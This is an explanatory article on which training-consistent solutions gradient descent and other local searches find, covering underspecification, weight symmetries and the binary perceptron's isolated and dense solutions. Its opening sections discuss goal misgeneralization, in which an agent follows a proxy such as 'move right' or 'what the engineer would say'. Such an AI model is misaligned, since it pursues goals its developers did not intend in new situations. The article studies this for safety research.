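# Which of many training-consistent solutions local optimizers find, and what that implies for acquired goals

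## Why do training data leave a network's weights, behavior and goals undetermined?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest networks have trillions of them. Training searches for weights that make the function do well on a set of examples or tasks. Usually a vast number of different weight settings do equally well, and training ends at one of them. Machine learning theorists have long asked which one training will find and whether anyone could predict it. The question also matters for AI safety, because two networks with the same training record can act differently in a situation that training did not include. If the networks control agents, that difference may amount to pursuing different goals.

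The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a network does on its training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step computes the direction in which the loss L rises fastest and moves the weights w a little the opposite way, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a noisy estimate of that direction, computed from a small batch of examples. Both are forms of *local search*, which moves from one setting of the weights to a nearby one without searching the whole space. When the network controls an agent, the function it computes is a *policy*, a rule (possibly random) that turns the agent's observations into actions. Reinforcement learning scores those actions with a numerical *reward* and adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

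A *training-consistent solution*, or solution for short, is a setting of the weights that fits all the training data or earns the maximum training reward. There are many solutions because networks are so flexible. The survey *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n points in d dimensions. For a thousand points in ten dimensions, 2,010 weights are enough. Large networks also reach zero training error on random labels, so a perfect fit cannot by itself explain why a network does well on new data.

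### Different weights, same function

Part of this freedom is redundancy. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines two networks as *functionally equivalent* when they give the same output for every possible input, whatever their weights. For example, swapping two hidden units (intermediate values computed between input and output) in the same layer, together with all the weights that lead into and out of them, gives a functionally equivalent network. A layer of ten hidden units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, all of which compute the same function.

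Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalog further cases in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If the hidden units apply tanh, reversing the sign of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This multiplies the number of equivalent settings of the ten-unit layer by 2¹⁰, to about 3.7 billion. If the units apply max(0, z), known as ReLU, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, so the equivalent settings form continuous surfaces. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have even more equivalent settings. Their attention layers depend on two of their weight matrices only through a product, which stays the same if one factor is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse.

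*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) points out that these symmetries come from the architecture and hold for any data or loss. Extra training data therefore cannot remove them. Equivalent weight settings produce the same output on every input, so the symmetries don't affect behavior directly. They matter indirectly because some functions have more redundancy than others. For example, Levine mentions that if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can have any values. A function that leaves some units idle in a network of fixed size therefore has extra free directions in weight space, and a search may find it more easily.

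### Same training record, different function

Unlike redundancy, which does not affect behavior, underspecification means that different functions agree on every training example but disagree on other inputs. Suppose a predictor computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁ and x₂ are equal and the correct output is their shared value. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. On the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the output is w₁ − w₂, which can be any number. More examples with x₁ = x₂ would not narrow the choice of weights, but one example in which they differ would determine both.

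Gradient descent nevertheless picks one solution. Started from w₁ = w₂ = 0, with squared error as the loss and small enough steps, it changes both weights by the same amount at every step and ends at (½, ½), which gives 0 on the new input. If x₁ is instead recorded in units that double its values, the first weight changes twice as much as the second at each step, and gradient descent ends at (⅖, ⅕). The output on the same new case, which now reads (2, −1), is ⅗, because the predictor relies more on x₁ than on x₂. The data contain the same information in both runs. The *inductive bias* of a learning process is whatever leads it to one solution rather than another, and here it depends on something as incidental as the choice of units.

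In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made the same comparison to equations with too few constraints, then looked for the problem in production-grade systems. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which are new examples from the same source as the training data. They varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a run's random elements, and then gave the resulting networks stress tests, which measure how a network handles particular changes in its input. Networks that did equally well on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests in all the areas examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

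If copies that differ only in their seed disagree, the training data contained too little information to determine which behavior they learned. Misleading data would instead make every copy go wrong in the same way. For example, if doctors have inked around the suspicious lesions in a set of skin photographs, a network trained on those photographs to diagnose lesions will rely on the ink however often it is retrained, because the ink does predict the label there. The ordinary held-out test cannot reveal the disagreement between copies, because its examples come from the situations in which they agree.

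### Why a goal is a claim about unseen situations

In a video game where a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, "move right" and "go to the coin" call for the same moves, so a policy that follows either one earns full reward. The training record of an agent that learned this game fits both descriptions equally well. Saying that the agent wants the coin is therefore a prediction about what it would do in a level where the coin is somewhere else.

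In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every situation available for training. In their example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If all the training labels are right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" are both optimal, and they give different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that is fully capable in the training situations, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges badly from it in other situations, then the method may return an agent that optimizes the wrong objective in new situations.

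That theorem's conclusion follows largely from its premise that the training method may return any capable agent, including a bad one. But gradient descent has an inductive bias, and the theorem doesn't assign a probability to any outcome. Levine poses the missing calculation as an open problem. If gradient descent trains a small network on a one-dimensional version of the coin game, what is the probability that the network follows "move right" when the coin is elsewhere? For linear policies, the answer is known and is determined by how the input is encoded, as in the two-weight predictor above. The problem is still open for networks of finite width, even those with two hidden units.

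Training data can leave a goal undetermined even when a few examples distinguish it from the alternatives. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. In most levels, every policy that is optimal for "go to the corner" is also optimal for "go to the cheese". Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction α of the training levels, and the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses no reward in the ordinary levels, so its *regret*, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and what its policy obtains, is at most α. If the cheese is displaced in one level in a thousand, the regret is at most 0.001, and training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum can leave the mouse's policy unchanged. This too is a result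 about what can happen, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias.

A system's *acquired goal* is the objective that best describes what it competently pursues, including outside its training situations. This definition is based on behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise counts behavior as consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well, without requiring the network to represent or desire the goal. Several goals can fit the same behavior, and observing the system in new situations narrows them down. For instance, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) places agents in mazes with pairs of objects and records which object they reach first, a choice that the training objective does not determine.

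*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Experiments with trained agents have produced it repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user supplies a goal that is a poor proxy for what they want. An agent that only gets stuck or acts at random in a new situation shows neither problem.

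Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict what it will do, because its actions also depend on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system has learned exactly what each treatment does to its ordinary patients. It now meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two causal models of the disease agree on everything observable in the ordinary patients but differ on the new ones. The first model gives the two treatments expected benefits of 0.2 and 0.8, and the second gives them 0.8 and 0.4. Two systems with the same goal and the same record would therefore prescribe different treatments if each believed a different model. This makes one odd choice in a new situation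 weak evidence of an odd goal, much weaker than a consistent pattern of competent choices.

### A network with three weights

A network with few enough weight settings to list can illustrate the question of which solution training finds. The perceptron is a single-layer network that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a version in which every weight and every input is either +1 or −1. With three weights, there are eight possible settings. If the only training example requires an output of +1 on the input (1, 1, 1), the solutions are the four settings with at least two positive weights.

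| Solution | Output on the new input (1, 1, −1) | Other solutions one sign flip away |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | +1 | 3 |
| (+, +, −) | +1 | 1 |
| (+, −, +) | −1 | 1 |
| (−, +, +) | −1 | 1 |

All eight settings compute different functions, so there is no redundancy, and all of the freedom is underspecification. Two of the four solutions output +1 on the new input, and two do not. A *typical solution* is one drawn uniformly at random. Here it is (+, +, +) a quarter of the time and outputs +1 on the new input half the time.

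Suppose that, instead of a uniform draw, a walk starts at any solution and moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighboring solution. From (+, +, +), every flip leads to another solution, but each of those has only (+, +, +) as a neighboring solution. The walk therefore returns to (+, +, +) every second step and spends half its time there, twice the share under the uniform draw. It spends a sixth of its time at each of the other three solutions, so the long-run chance of +1 on the new input rises from one half to ½ + ⅙ = ⅔.

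A different local search has the opposite effect. It starts at one of the eight settings at random, flips randomly chosen weights until the example fits, then stops. Every neighbor of (+, +, +) is also a solution. These neighbors kept the endless walk near (+, +, +), but they make a search that starts outside the solutions stop before reaching it. The search therefore ends at (+, +, +) only if it starts there, which happens one time in eight, and the chance of +1 on the new input drops to 5⁄12.

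The distribution from which weights are drawn can also make some solutions more likely than others before any search begins. Suppose each weight is positive with probability ⅔, and we redraw all three until they fit the example. Each draw gives (+, +, +) with probability 8⁄27 and each of the other three solutions with probability 4⁄27, so (+, +, +) makes up two fifths of the successful draws.

| Procedure | Share of (+, +, +) | Chance of +1 on (1, 1, −1) |
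|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw from the solutions | 1⁄4 | 1⁄2 |
| Redrawing weights that favor + by two to one | 2⁄5 | 3⁄5 |
| Endless walk among neighboring solutions | 1⁄2 | 2⁄3 |
| Search that stops at the first solution | 1⁄8 | 5⁄12 |

Arguments about trained networks often confuse three quantities that this table illustrates. The first, *count*, is the number of solutions that have some property. Here, two of the four solutions output +1 on the new input. The second, *volume*, is the share of weight space that those solutions occupy under a stated probability measure. If all eight weight settings are equally probable, volume is count divided by eight, but under a measure that favors positive weights, sets of solutions with equal counts can have different volumes. With real-valued weights there are infinitely many solutions, so only volume is useful. If the vector of three weights is equally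 likely to point in any direction, solutions that output +1 on the new input occupy about 61% of the volume that fits the training example.

*Reachability* is the probability that a particular algorithm, from a particular starting point, ends at a solution with the property. It depends both on how the solutions are arranged relative to one another and on the algorithm's rule for moving and stopping. In large networks, researchers describe the arrangement with local entropy, a measure of how crowded the solutions are. Predicting the result of training from the count or volume of solutions requires a further argument that links the count or volume to the algorithm in use.

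The example illustrates these distinctions but is not evidence about real networks. Its numbers follow from the geometry of a cube with eight corners, and using (−1, −1, 1) as the new input would change every +1 in the last column to −1. The example is also much smaller than the perceptrons in Baldassi and colleagues' experiments. A perceptron with N weights has 2ᴺ settings, and in those experiments N was in the thousands.

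## Which solutions do simple algorithms find when almost all solutions are isolated?

Nobody can list all the solutions of a perceptron with thousands of weights, as we could with three. But physicists who study large disordered systems can estimate how many solutions there are and how far apart they lie, and compare those estimates with the solutions that algorithms find. Their main test case is the *binary perceptron*, which is the ±1 network from the three-weight example with any number N of weights. Its weighted sum is W·ξ = W₁ξ₁ + … + W_Nξ_N, where W are the weights and ξ are the inputs. An odd N keeps this sum from being zero. The training set contains αN patterns, each with N random inputs and a random required output. α is therefore the number of patterns per weight, and a larger α makes the task harder.

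A given weight setting gives the right output on a random pattern with probability ½, so it fits all αN patterns with probability 2⁻ᵅᴺ. Since there are 2ᴺ settings, the expected number of solutions is 2⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾ᴺ, which exceeds 1 whenever α < 1. However, a few training sets with exceptionally many solutions inflate this average, and a typical training set has far fewer. Krauth and Mézard calculated in 1989 that typical training sets have no solutions above α ≈ 0.833, a limit known as the *capacity*. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) summarizes the proofs that have since confirmed this value. Below the capacity, the number of solutions grows exponentially with N.

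### Why local search should fail

The distance d between two weight settings is the fraction of weights in which they differ, so two unrelated settings are about ½ apart. Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, calculated how many solutions lie at each distance from a typical solution. At every α above zero, they found no other solutions within a minimum distance, which grows with α. A typical solution is therefore an *isolated solution*, meaning that a search must change a fixed fraction of all the weights to reach the nearest other solution. If that fraction were 1%, the search would have to change 100 weights in a network of 10,000 and 10,000 weights in a network of a million. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, have since proved that almost all solutions are isolated at every α.

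Solutions are isolated because every weight contributes to every sum. Flipping one weight moves each sum up or down by 2, which can make a correct output wrong only if its sum was 1 away from zero. A sum of N random signs typically has a size of about √N, so the number of patterns with sums this close to zero is proportional to √N. With 1,001 weights and α = 0.4, a rough estimate gives 20 such patterns. A given flip makes each of the 20 outputs wrong with probability ½, so it has about a one in a million chance of leaving them all correct. The chance that any of the 1,001 possible flips leads to another solution is then about one in a thousand. Flipping more weights at once gives more combinations to try but also puts more patterns at risk. Gong and Li show that the added risk outweighs the extra combinations until the flips amount to a fixed fraction of all the weights.

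Huang and Kabashima concluded that this arrangement should defeat any search that changes a few weights at a time. The search can also get stuck in *local minima*, settings that still make errors but that no small change improves, and these far outnumber the solutions. For any fixed α, the time needed should therefore grow exponentially with N. The time simulated annealing needs does grow this way. It flips random weights, keeps the flips that reduce the number of errors, and accepts harmful flips less and less often.

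Four other algorithms did much better than the theory predicted. *Reinforced belief propagation* passes numerical messages between weights and patterns to estimate, for each weight, the share of solutions in which it is +1. It then pushes each weight a little toward its more common sign and repeats the estimate until every weight has settled. It finds solutions up to α ≈ 0.74, and a closely related algorithm, reinforced max-sum, reaches about 0.75. SBPI, a much cruder algorithm derived from reinforced belief propagation, takes one pattern at a time and adjusts a hidden state with a few levels behind each weight, using only information available at that weight. SBPI and a further simplification, CP+R, still reach about 0.69.

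In the tests that Baldassi and colleagues summarized in 2015, the running times of all four algorithms grew almost in proportion to input size. Those figures come from simulation. According to Li and Schoenbach, the best proven guarantee for an efficient algorithm extends only to α = 0.327.

### What surrounds the solutions that algorithms find

Baldassi and colleagues looked for an explanation near the solutions that the algorithms had returned. They started random walks at these solutions, flipping one weight at a time and accepting only flips that led to another solution. The walks traveled distances proportional to N, whereas a walk from an isolated solution could not take a single step. From samples taken during the walks, the researchers estimated that the number of solutions at a given distance grew exponentially with N. The existence of these neighbors does not depend on any theory,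 because a computer can check every setting on a walk against the training patterns.

Flipping one weight at a time misses any solution that can be reached only by flipping several at once. For a second estimate, the same researchers used belief propagation to count the solutions around one that SBPI had found in a network of 10,001 weights. At α = 0.4, both estimates were higher than the prediction for a typical solution.

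In the three-weight example, a search that stopped at the first solution it met usually missed the most crowded one. In the large perceptron, searches tend to find crowded solutions, probably because a search can fail. With three weights, every setting is at most two flips from a solution, so the search always ends at one. With thousands of weights, a search with only isolated solutions nearby will usually get stuck in a local minimum and return nothing, so the solutions available for study come only from searches that succeeded.

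### Local entropy

A calculation that gives every solution equal weight cannot detect crowded places if they hold only a tiny share of the solutions. Baldassi and colleagues therefore gave each solution W a weight of n(W, d)ʸ. Here n(W, d) is the number of solutions at distance d from W, and y sets how strongly crowding counts. They then calculated the free energy of the reweighted collection, a quantity from which physicists derive its average properties:

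F(d, y) = −(1/(N·y)) · log Σ n(W, d)ʸ

The sum runs over all solutions W. In the three-weight example, (+, +, +) has three neighboring solutions, and each of the other three solutions has one. With y = 0, all four count equally, so (+, +, +) has a share of ¼. With y = 1, its share is 3⁄6 = ½, the same as in the endless walk among neighboring solutions. With y = 2 it is 9⁄12 = ¾, and with y = 3 it is 27⁄30 = 9⁄10. As y grows, the solutions with the most neighbors dominate the sum.

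The *local entropy* is the logarithm of the number of solutions at a given distance from a reference solution, divided by the number of weights:

S(d) = (1/N) · ⟨log n(W, d)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over random training sets and over reference solutions W, weighted as above. In a network of 10,000 weights, a local entropy of 0.05 means there are e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, solutions at that distance. If there were no training patterns, every setting of the weights would be a solution and S(d) would equal −d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d). Training patterns can only remove solutions, so S(d) cannot exceed this value.

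Around a typical solution, the local entropy is not positive at short distances. Around the most crowded solutions, the calculation gives a positive value at short distances for every α below the capacity. Very close to the reference solution, the value almost reaches its ceiling, which means that nearly every weight setting there is also a solution. A *dense region* is a part of weight space in which a solution has exponentially many other solutions close by. Such regions can exist even though almost all solutions are isolated, because they are so rare. Gong and Li prove that solutions with exponentially many close neighbors make up an exponentially small fraction of the total. The dense regions shrink as α rises and vanish at the capacity.

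Later work explained that these regions contain solutions with large margins. A solution's *margin* κ is the distance between zero and the sum closest to it, divided by √N. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, calculated that the largest margin available at α = 0.5 is about 0.418. At that margin, every sum in a network of 2,001 weights is at least about 18.7 from zero. Flipping nine weights changes a sum by at most 18, so any nine flips leave all the outputs correct. Such a solution has none of the near-zero sums that isolate a typical one.

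High-margin solutions are exponentially rare and isolated from other solutions with the same margin. But they lie closer together than typical solutions do, and each is surrounded by exponentially many lower-margin solutions, which merge into the dense regions. To test this account, the 2021 paper took ten training sets for networks of 2,001 weights and ran an algorithm that searches for the densest regions. The local entropy around the solutions it found was only slightly higher than the value calculated for maximum-margin solutions.

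### How reliable the calculation is

The calculations of isolated solutions and of dense regions both use the *replica method* to average log Z over random training sets, where Z is a sum over solutions. Averaging Zᵐ for a whole number m is easier than averaging the logarithm directly, because Zᵐ describes m copies, or replicas, of the network that share one training set. Physicists calculate the average of Zᵐ for whole numbers, then treat m as continuous and let it shrink to zero, where (Zᵐ − 1)/m approaches log Z. They have no general proof that this step is valid. They must also assume something about how similar the copies are to one another. The simplest assumption, *replica symmetry*, is that all equivalent pairs are equally similar.

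For dense regions, replica symmetry breaks down when y is large, and the calculated number of reference solutions falls below one, which is impossible. Baldassi and colleagues used the largest y that avoided this result, so the local entropies they report are probably a little too low. The companion paper *Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) no longer required the reference setting to be a solution and let the copies fall into groups. A smaller inconsistency remained, but the local entropy hardly changed. Simulated searches in networks of 201 weights agreed reasonably well with the calculated curves.

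The random walks show directly that the algorithms' solutions have other solutions around them, both near and far. The evidence is weaker for the claim that dense regions exist at every α up to the capacity, and for the curves that describe their shape, because both came from the replica method.

### Where the dense regions break up

Up to α ≈ 0.77, the number of solutions keeps rising with distance from the center of a dense region, until typical solutions, which are far more numerous, make up most of the count. Above this threshold, the calculated count dips over a range of distances, and by α = 0.79 its curve has a gap. Baldassi and colleagues suggested that the dense cores belong to one huge connected structure below the threshold, and that this structure breaks up above it. Each core would then have a zone around it with few or no solutions, and a search from outside could hardly find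 it.

They called this interpretation speculative, and replica symmetry gives contradictory results in exactly this range. Other calculations put the change at similar values. *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* (Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues, 2016) revised the estimate to 0.76, and the 2021 calculation based on high-margin solutions gives about 0.73. *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2025) used a different technique, random duality theory, and found the change between 0.77 and 0.78. Stojnic's *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025) used a related technique to calculate where efficient algorithms must stop working and obtained 0.7764.

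| α | What happens there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.327 | The best proved guarantee for an efficient algorithm ends | Proof |
| About 0.69 | SBPI and CP+R reach their limit | Simulation |
| 0.74 to 0.75 | Reinforced belief propagation and max-sum reach their limits | Simulation |
| 0.73 to 0.78 | Dense regions appear to break up | Replica method and random duality theory |
| 0.833 | Solutions run out | Replica method, later proof |

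The best algorithms thus stop finding solutions just below the threshold where the dense regions seem to break up, although solutions still exist above it. This is expected if the algorithms depend on dense regions, but the closeness of the two thresholds does not show that one causes the other. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) still presents the breakup as a conjecture. It is also unclear what lies above the threshold. In the 2016 paper, Baldassi and colleagues could not find separated dense regions in large simulated networks, and they left open whether those regions exist or only appear in the equations.

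### A teacher that the student does not find

Random required outputs contain no rule to learn, so they say nothing about performance on new inputs. In the *teacher–student* version of the problem, another binary perceptron, the teacher, supplies the required outputs. The teacher's own weights are then always a solution. Exponentially many others remain until α = 1.245, and beyond that point the teacher is the only one. The *generalization error* is the probability that the trained network, the student, disagrees with the teacher on a new random input:

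p = (1/π) · arccos(W·Wᵀ/N)

Here Wᵀ is the teacher's weights, and W·Wᵀ/N is the *overlap*, which is 1 when the two networks are identical and 0 when they agree on half of their weights. A student that matches the teacher on three quarters of the weights has an overlap of ½ and gets a third of new inputs wrong. A student that matches on 95% of the weights still gets about 14% wrong.

The replica calculation of Baldassi and colleagues found that typical solutions are isolated here too, and the teacher is isolated in the same way. It differs from other typical solutions only in generalizing perfectly. In simulations at α = 0.5 with 1,001 weights, belief propagation found as few solutions near the teacher as the calculation predicts for a typical solution, but many more near a solution found by SBPI. This difference also shows that belief propagation does not report many solutions around every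 reference point.

The solutions from SBPI generalized better than typical solutions. In networks of 10,001 weights, their error closely matched the calculated error of solutions in dense regions. Averaging explains why solutions in a dense region generalize better even though the teacher is not in one. Suppose that any two typical solutions have an overlap of ½. The teacher is itself typical, so a typical student errs on a third of new inputs. Averaging the weights of a great many typical solutions cancels their individual peculiarities, which raises the cosine of the angle with the teacher from ½ to √½ ≈ 0.71 and lowers the error to a quarter.

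Baldassi and colleagues calculated that an average over all solutions has the lowest error. A single binary network usually cannot match that average, but it can come closer than a typical solution does. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues, 2016) suggests that a solution in a dense region represents the whole region around it, which would give it part of the benefit of averaging.

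The algorithm therefore need not end up near the teacher, the rule that generated the data. While many solutions still fit the data, the algorithm returns one that resembles the teacher more than a typical solution does but is still a different function. Its good performance on new inputs is no evidence that the algorithm has recovered the teacher, and nothing about the teacher's surroundings would lead a search for dense regions there.

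With enough data, the algorithms can find even an isolated solution. They perform well in the teacher–student problem except when α is between about 1 and 1.5. Above that range, the teacher is the only solution left, so performing well means finding an isolated solution. The algorithms can do this because, with enough patterns, the errors guide the search to the teacher.

How far this transfers to other networks depends on a symmetry of the model. Reversing the sign of one input throughout the data turns one teacher into another that differs in one weight, and random patterns are statistically unchanged by the reversal. All teachers are therefore equivalent, and none can have unusually many solutions nearby on average. Larger networks lack this equivalence because many more weight settings produce some functions than others. An intended rule that many weight settings produce could lie in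 a dense region of solutions, unlike the perceptron's teacher.

### Handwritten digits and weights with several values

Baldassi and colleagues also extended CP+R to binary-weight networks with more than one layer and trained them on real rather than random data. They used MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of which are reserved for testing. The smallest network that fitted every training image had 330 hidden units and about 165,000 trainable weights, and it misclassified about 2.4% of the test images. A network with 16,200 hidden units and about eight million trainable weights misclassified 1.25%. Neither fitting the training set perfectly nor enlarging the network made the test results worse.

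A random walk from one of these solutions again found a large connected set of others. As the walk moved away from its starting point, the density of solutions fell and the test error rose, so the algorithm had stopped in one of the better parts of the set. This evidence comes entirely from simulation, and it is weaker than the evidence for the perceptron in one respect, because nobody could draw a typical solution of the MNIST network for comparison. The experiment therefore does not establish that most of the network's solutions are isolated or that they generalize worse.

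In 2016, Baldassi and colleagues extended the analysis from weights with two possible values to weights that can be any whole number from 0 to L, and also allowed inputs that are mostly zero. Using the replica method, they again found that typical solutions are isolated and that rare dense regions exist in every version they examined. The dense regions persisted to more than 90% of the capacity in all the versions tested. For example, when the weights are 0 or 1 and half the inputs are active, the capacity is 0.59 and the regions appear to break up at about 0.54, while SBPI finds solutions up to slightly above 0.5. Each additional weight value raises the capacity by less than the one before. They expected the break-up point and the capacity to meet as the number of values grows without limit and the weights become effectively continuous.

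### Searching for dense regions directly

If dense regions make learning possible, an algorithm that looks for them should do well even if it ignores training errors. Baldassi and colleagues built such an algorithm, *Entropy-driven Monte Carlo*, in their 2015 companion paper. It starts from a random weight setting and proposes to flip one weight at a time. For each proposal, it runs belief propagation to estimate how many solutions surround the new setting, counting nearer ones more heavily. In its simplest form, it accepts only flips that do not lower this estimate. It then gradually narrows the neighborhood it considers, which is called *scoping*. A setting whose immediate surroundings consist almost entirely of solutions is very likely to be a solution itself, so the search reaches zero errors without directly minimizing them.

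The researchers compared Entropy-driven Monte Carlo with simulated annealing on networks of 201 to 1,601 weights. At α = 0.3, the number of steps grew roughly as N¹·²³ for Entropy-driven Monte Carlo and exponentially for simulated annealing. For the largest networks, the fitted curves give about 4,700 steps for Entropy-driven Monte Carlo and about seven billion for simulated annealing. At α = 0.6, simulated annealing solved none of the problems with 401 weights, even with the slowest cooling they tried. Entropy-driven Monte Carlo solved every problem at both values of α, and its steps at α = 0.6 grew roughly as N¹·⁷⁴. Each step takes a lot of computation because it includes a run of belief propagation, and the algorithm takes much longer overall than reinforced belief propagation. It is useful as an experiment because it shows that the kind of one-flip search that gets trapped when guided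 by the number of errors can succeed when guided by the number of neighboring solutions.

A simpler method avoids estimating local entropy. In their 2016 work on the effectiveness of learning, Baldassi and colleagues trained several copies of a network on the same data and added a force that pulled the copies together. Nearby copies can all fit the data only where solutions are close together, so the force steers them away from isolated solutions. With three copies at α = 0.3, the number of steps simulated annealing needed grew roughly as N¹·⁷. Without the force, the number grew exponentially, and they could not solve any problem with 6,401 weights in a reasonable time.

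These two algorithms favor dense regions by design, whereas SBPI and its relatives don't explicitly measure density. In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) report that SBPI and the reinforced algorithms are still biased toward clustered solutions. This bias is specific to particular algorithms on a particular kind of problem. Ordinary simulated annealing, which is also a local search, mostly fails here. In a perceptron with continuous weights, the same researchers found that algorithms still succeed after the widest dense regions have broken up.

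## What has been proved about isolated and clustered solutions?

The case for rare dense regions first rested on simulations and the replica method, but mathematicians have since proved much of it. In 2026 they showed that almost all solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated, and that two broad classes of algorithm cannot be relied on to find these isolated solutions. They proved several of the results first for a variant of the model that is easier to analyze.

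### The symmetric binary perceptron

Multiplying each pattern by its required output turns every requirement of the original perceptron into the same one: the sum W·ξ must be positive. A stricter or looser version requires W·ξ ≥ κ√N, where κ is now a required margin. The *symmetric binary perceptron*, which Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová introduced in 2019, instead requires every sum to be close to zero:

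|W·ξ| ≤ κ√N for every pattern ξ

If W satisfies this, so does −W, and the average of all solutions is therefore zero. In the original model, the average is expected to be a nonzero vector that varies with the training set. Because of that variation, a typical training set has far fewer solutions than the expected number, and the simple estimate of the capacity gave 1 instead of 0.833.

In the symmetric model, the simple estimate of capacity is correct. A random weight setting meets one requirement with probability P, the chance that a standard normal variable lies between −κ and κ. The expected number of solutions is 2ᴺPᵅᴺ, which drops below 1 when α exceeds −log 2 / log P. For κ = 1, P is about 0.683 and the capacity is about 1.82.

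Symmetry also lets researchers study a typical solution by *planting* one, which means choosing W first and then drawing patterns that W satisfies. A short calculation shows that a planted solution is isolated. Perkins and Xu, and then Abbe, Li and Sly, used different methods in 2021 to prove that typical solutions for ordinary random patterns are isolated too. In the original model, planting makes every pattern lean slightly toward W, and a statistical test can detect the combined effect. The original model therefore needed a different proof, which took until October 2026.

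### Almost all solutions are isolated

The theorem of Gong and Li holds for every α > 0 and every required margin, and for inputs drawn independently from any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With probability at least 1 − e^(−c√N), all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions are more than δN flips from every other solution, for some positive constants c and δ.

The √N appears because any single flip could push roughly √N near-boundary sums across the boundary. A given flip leads to another solution with probability about e^(−c√N), which suggests that the bound has the right order.

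The obstacle to a proof was that nobody could control how the total number of solutions, Z, fluctuates in the original model. Z is the denominator of the fraction of solutions that are not isolated. Gong and Li avoided this problem by making the number of patterns random, with a Poisson distribution. If the patterns are then grouped by which weight settings they rule out, the group sizes are independent of each other.

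Adding a pattern that a fixed solution W satisfies can only remove other solutions. It can therefore make a nearby setting V less likely to survive and make 1/Z larger, but never the reverse. Because these two quantities can only move in opposite directions, the FKG inequality implies that the expected value of their product is at most the product of their expected values, and Z drops out of the calculation.

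One random pattern separates W from a setting k flips away with a probability of order √(k/N), so all αN patterns fail to separate them with probability at most about e^(−c√(kN)). If k = xN, the logarithm of this bound is −cN√x, while the logarithm of the number of settings k flips away is at most N·x(1 + log(1/x)). At x = 0.0001, the first expression is −0.01cN and the second is about 0.001N. For all small enough x, the first is larger in magnitude than the second, and the threshold on x sets δ.

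### A rare cluster that an algorithm can find

Even if almost all solutions are isolated, the rest can form large clusters. A *cluster* is a set of solutions in which any one can be reached from any other by changing one weight at a time, with a solution at every step. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that in the symmetric model, for every κ > 0 and small enough α, there is very probably a cluster of diameter N, which means it contains two solutions that differ in every weight. In the original model, the diameter is at least (1 − ε)N for any chosen ε > 0, again for small enough α. An algorithm finds a solution in such a cluster in time proportional to N².

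The proof covers only very small α. With the constants it uses, it requires α below 0.0001, or fewer than one pattern per 10,000 weights, for the original model at zero margin. For the symmetric model with κ = 1, it requires fewer than one pattern per 343 million weights. The clusters may well survive at much larger α.

The *multiscale majority algorithm* adapts a method that Kim and Roche published in 1998. For the original model with ±1 inputs, it works as follows:

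1. Give most of the weights arbitrary signs.
2. Take a block of the remaining weights and let the patterns vote on each one. A pattern votes for the sign that would raise its own sum.
3. Let only the patterns with the lowest sums vote on the next, smaller block, and repeat until no weights are left.

Voting helps because a majority agrees with each voter slightly more than half the time (about 54% with 101 voters). Each weight set by vote therefore raises each voter's sum a little on average. In the proof at zero margin, the first vote raises every sum by about 10√N, whereas the sums left by the arbitrary signs are typically about √N in size. After that, only a tiny fraction of patterns still need their sums raised. In the symmetric model, patterns vote to pull their sums back toward zero.

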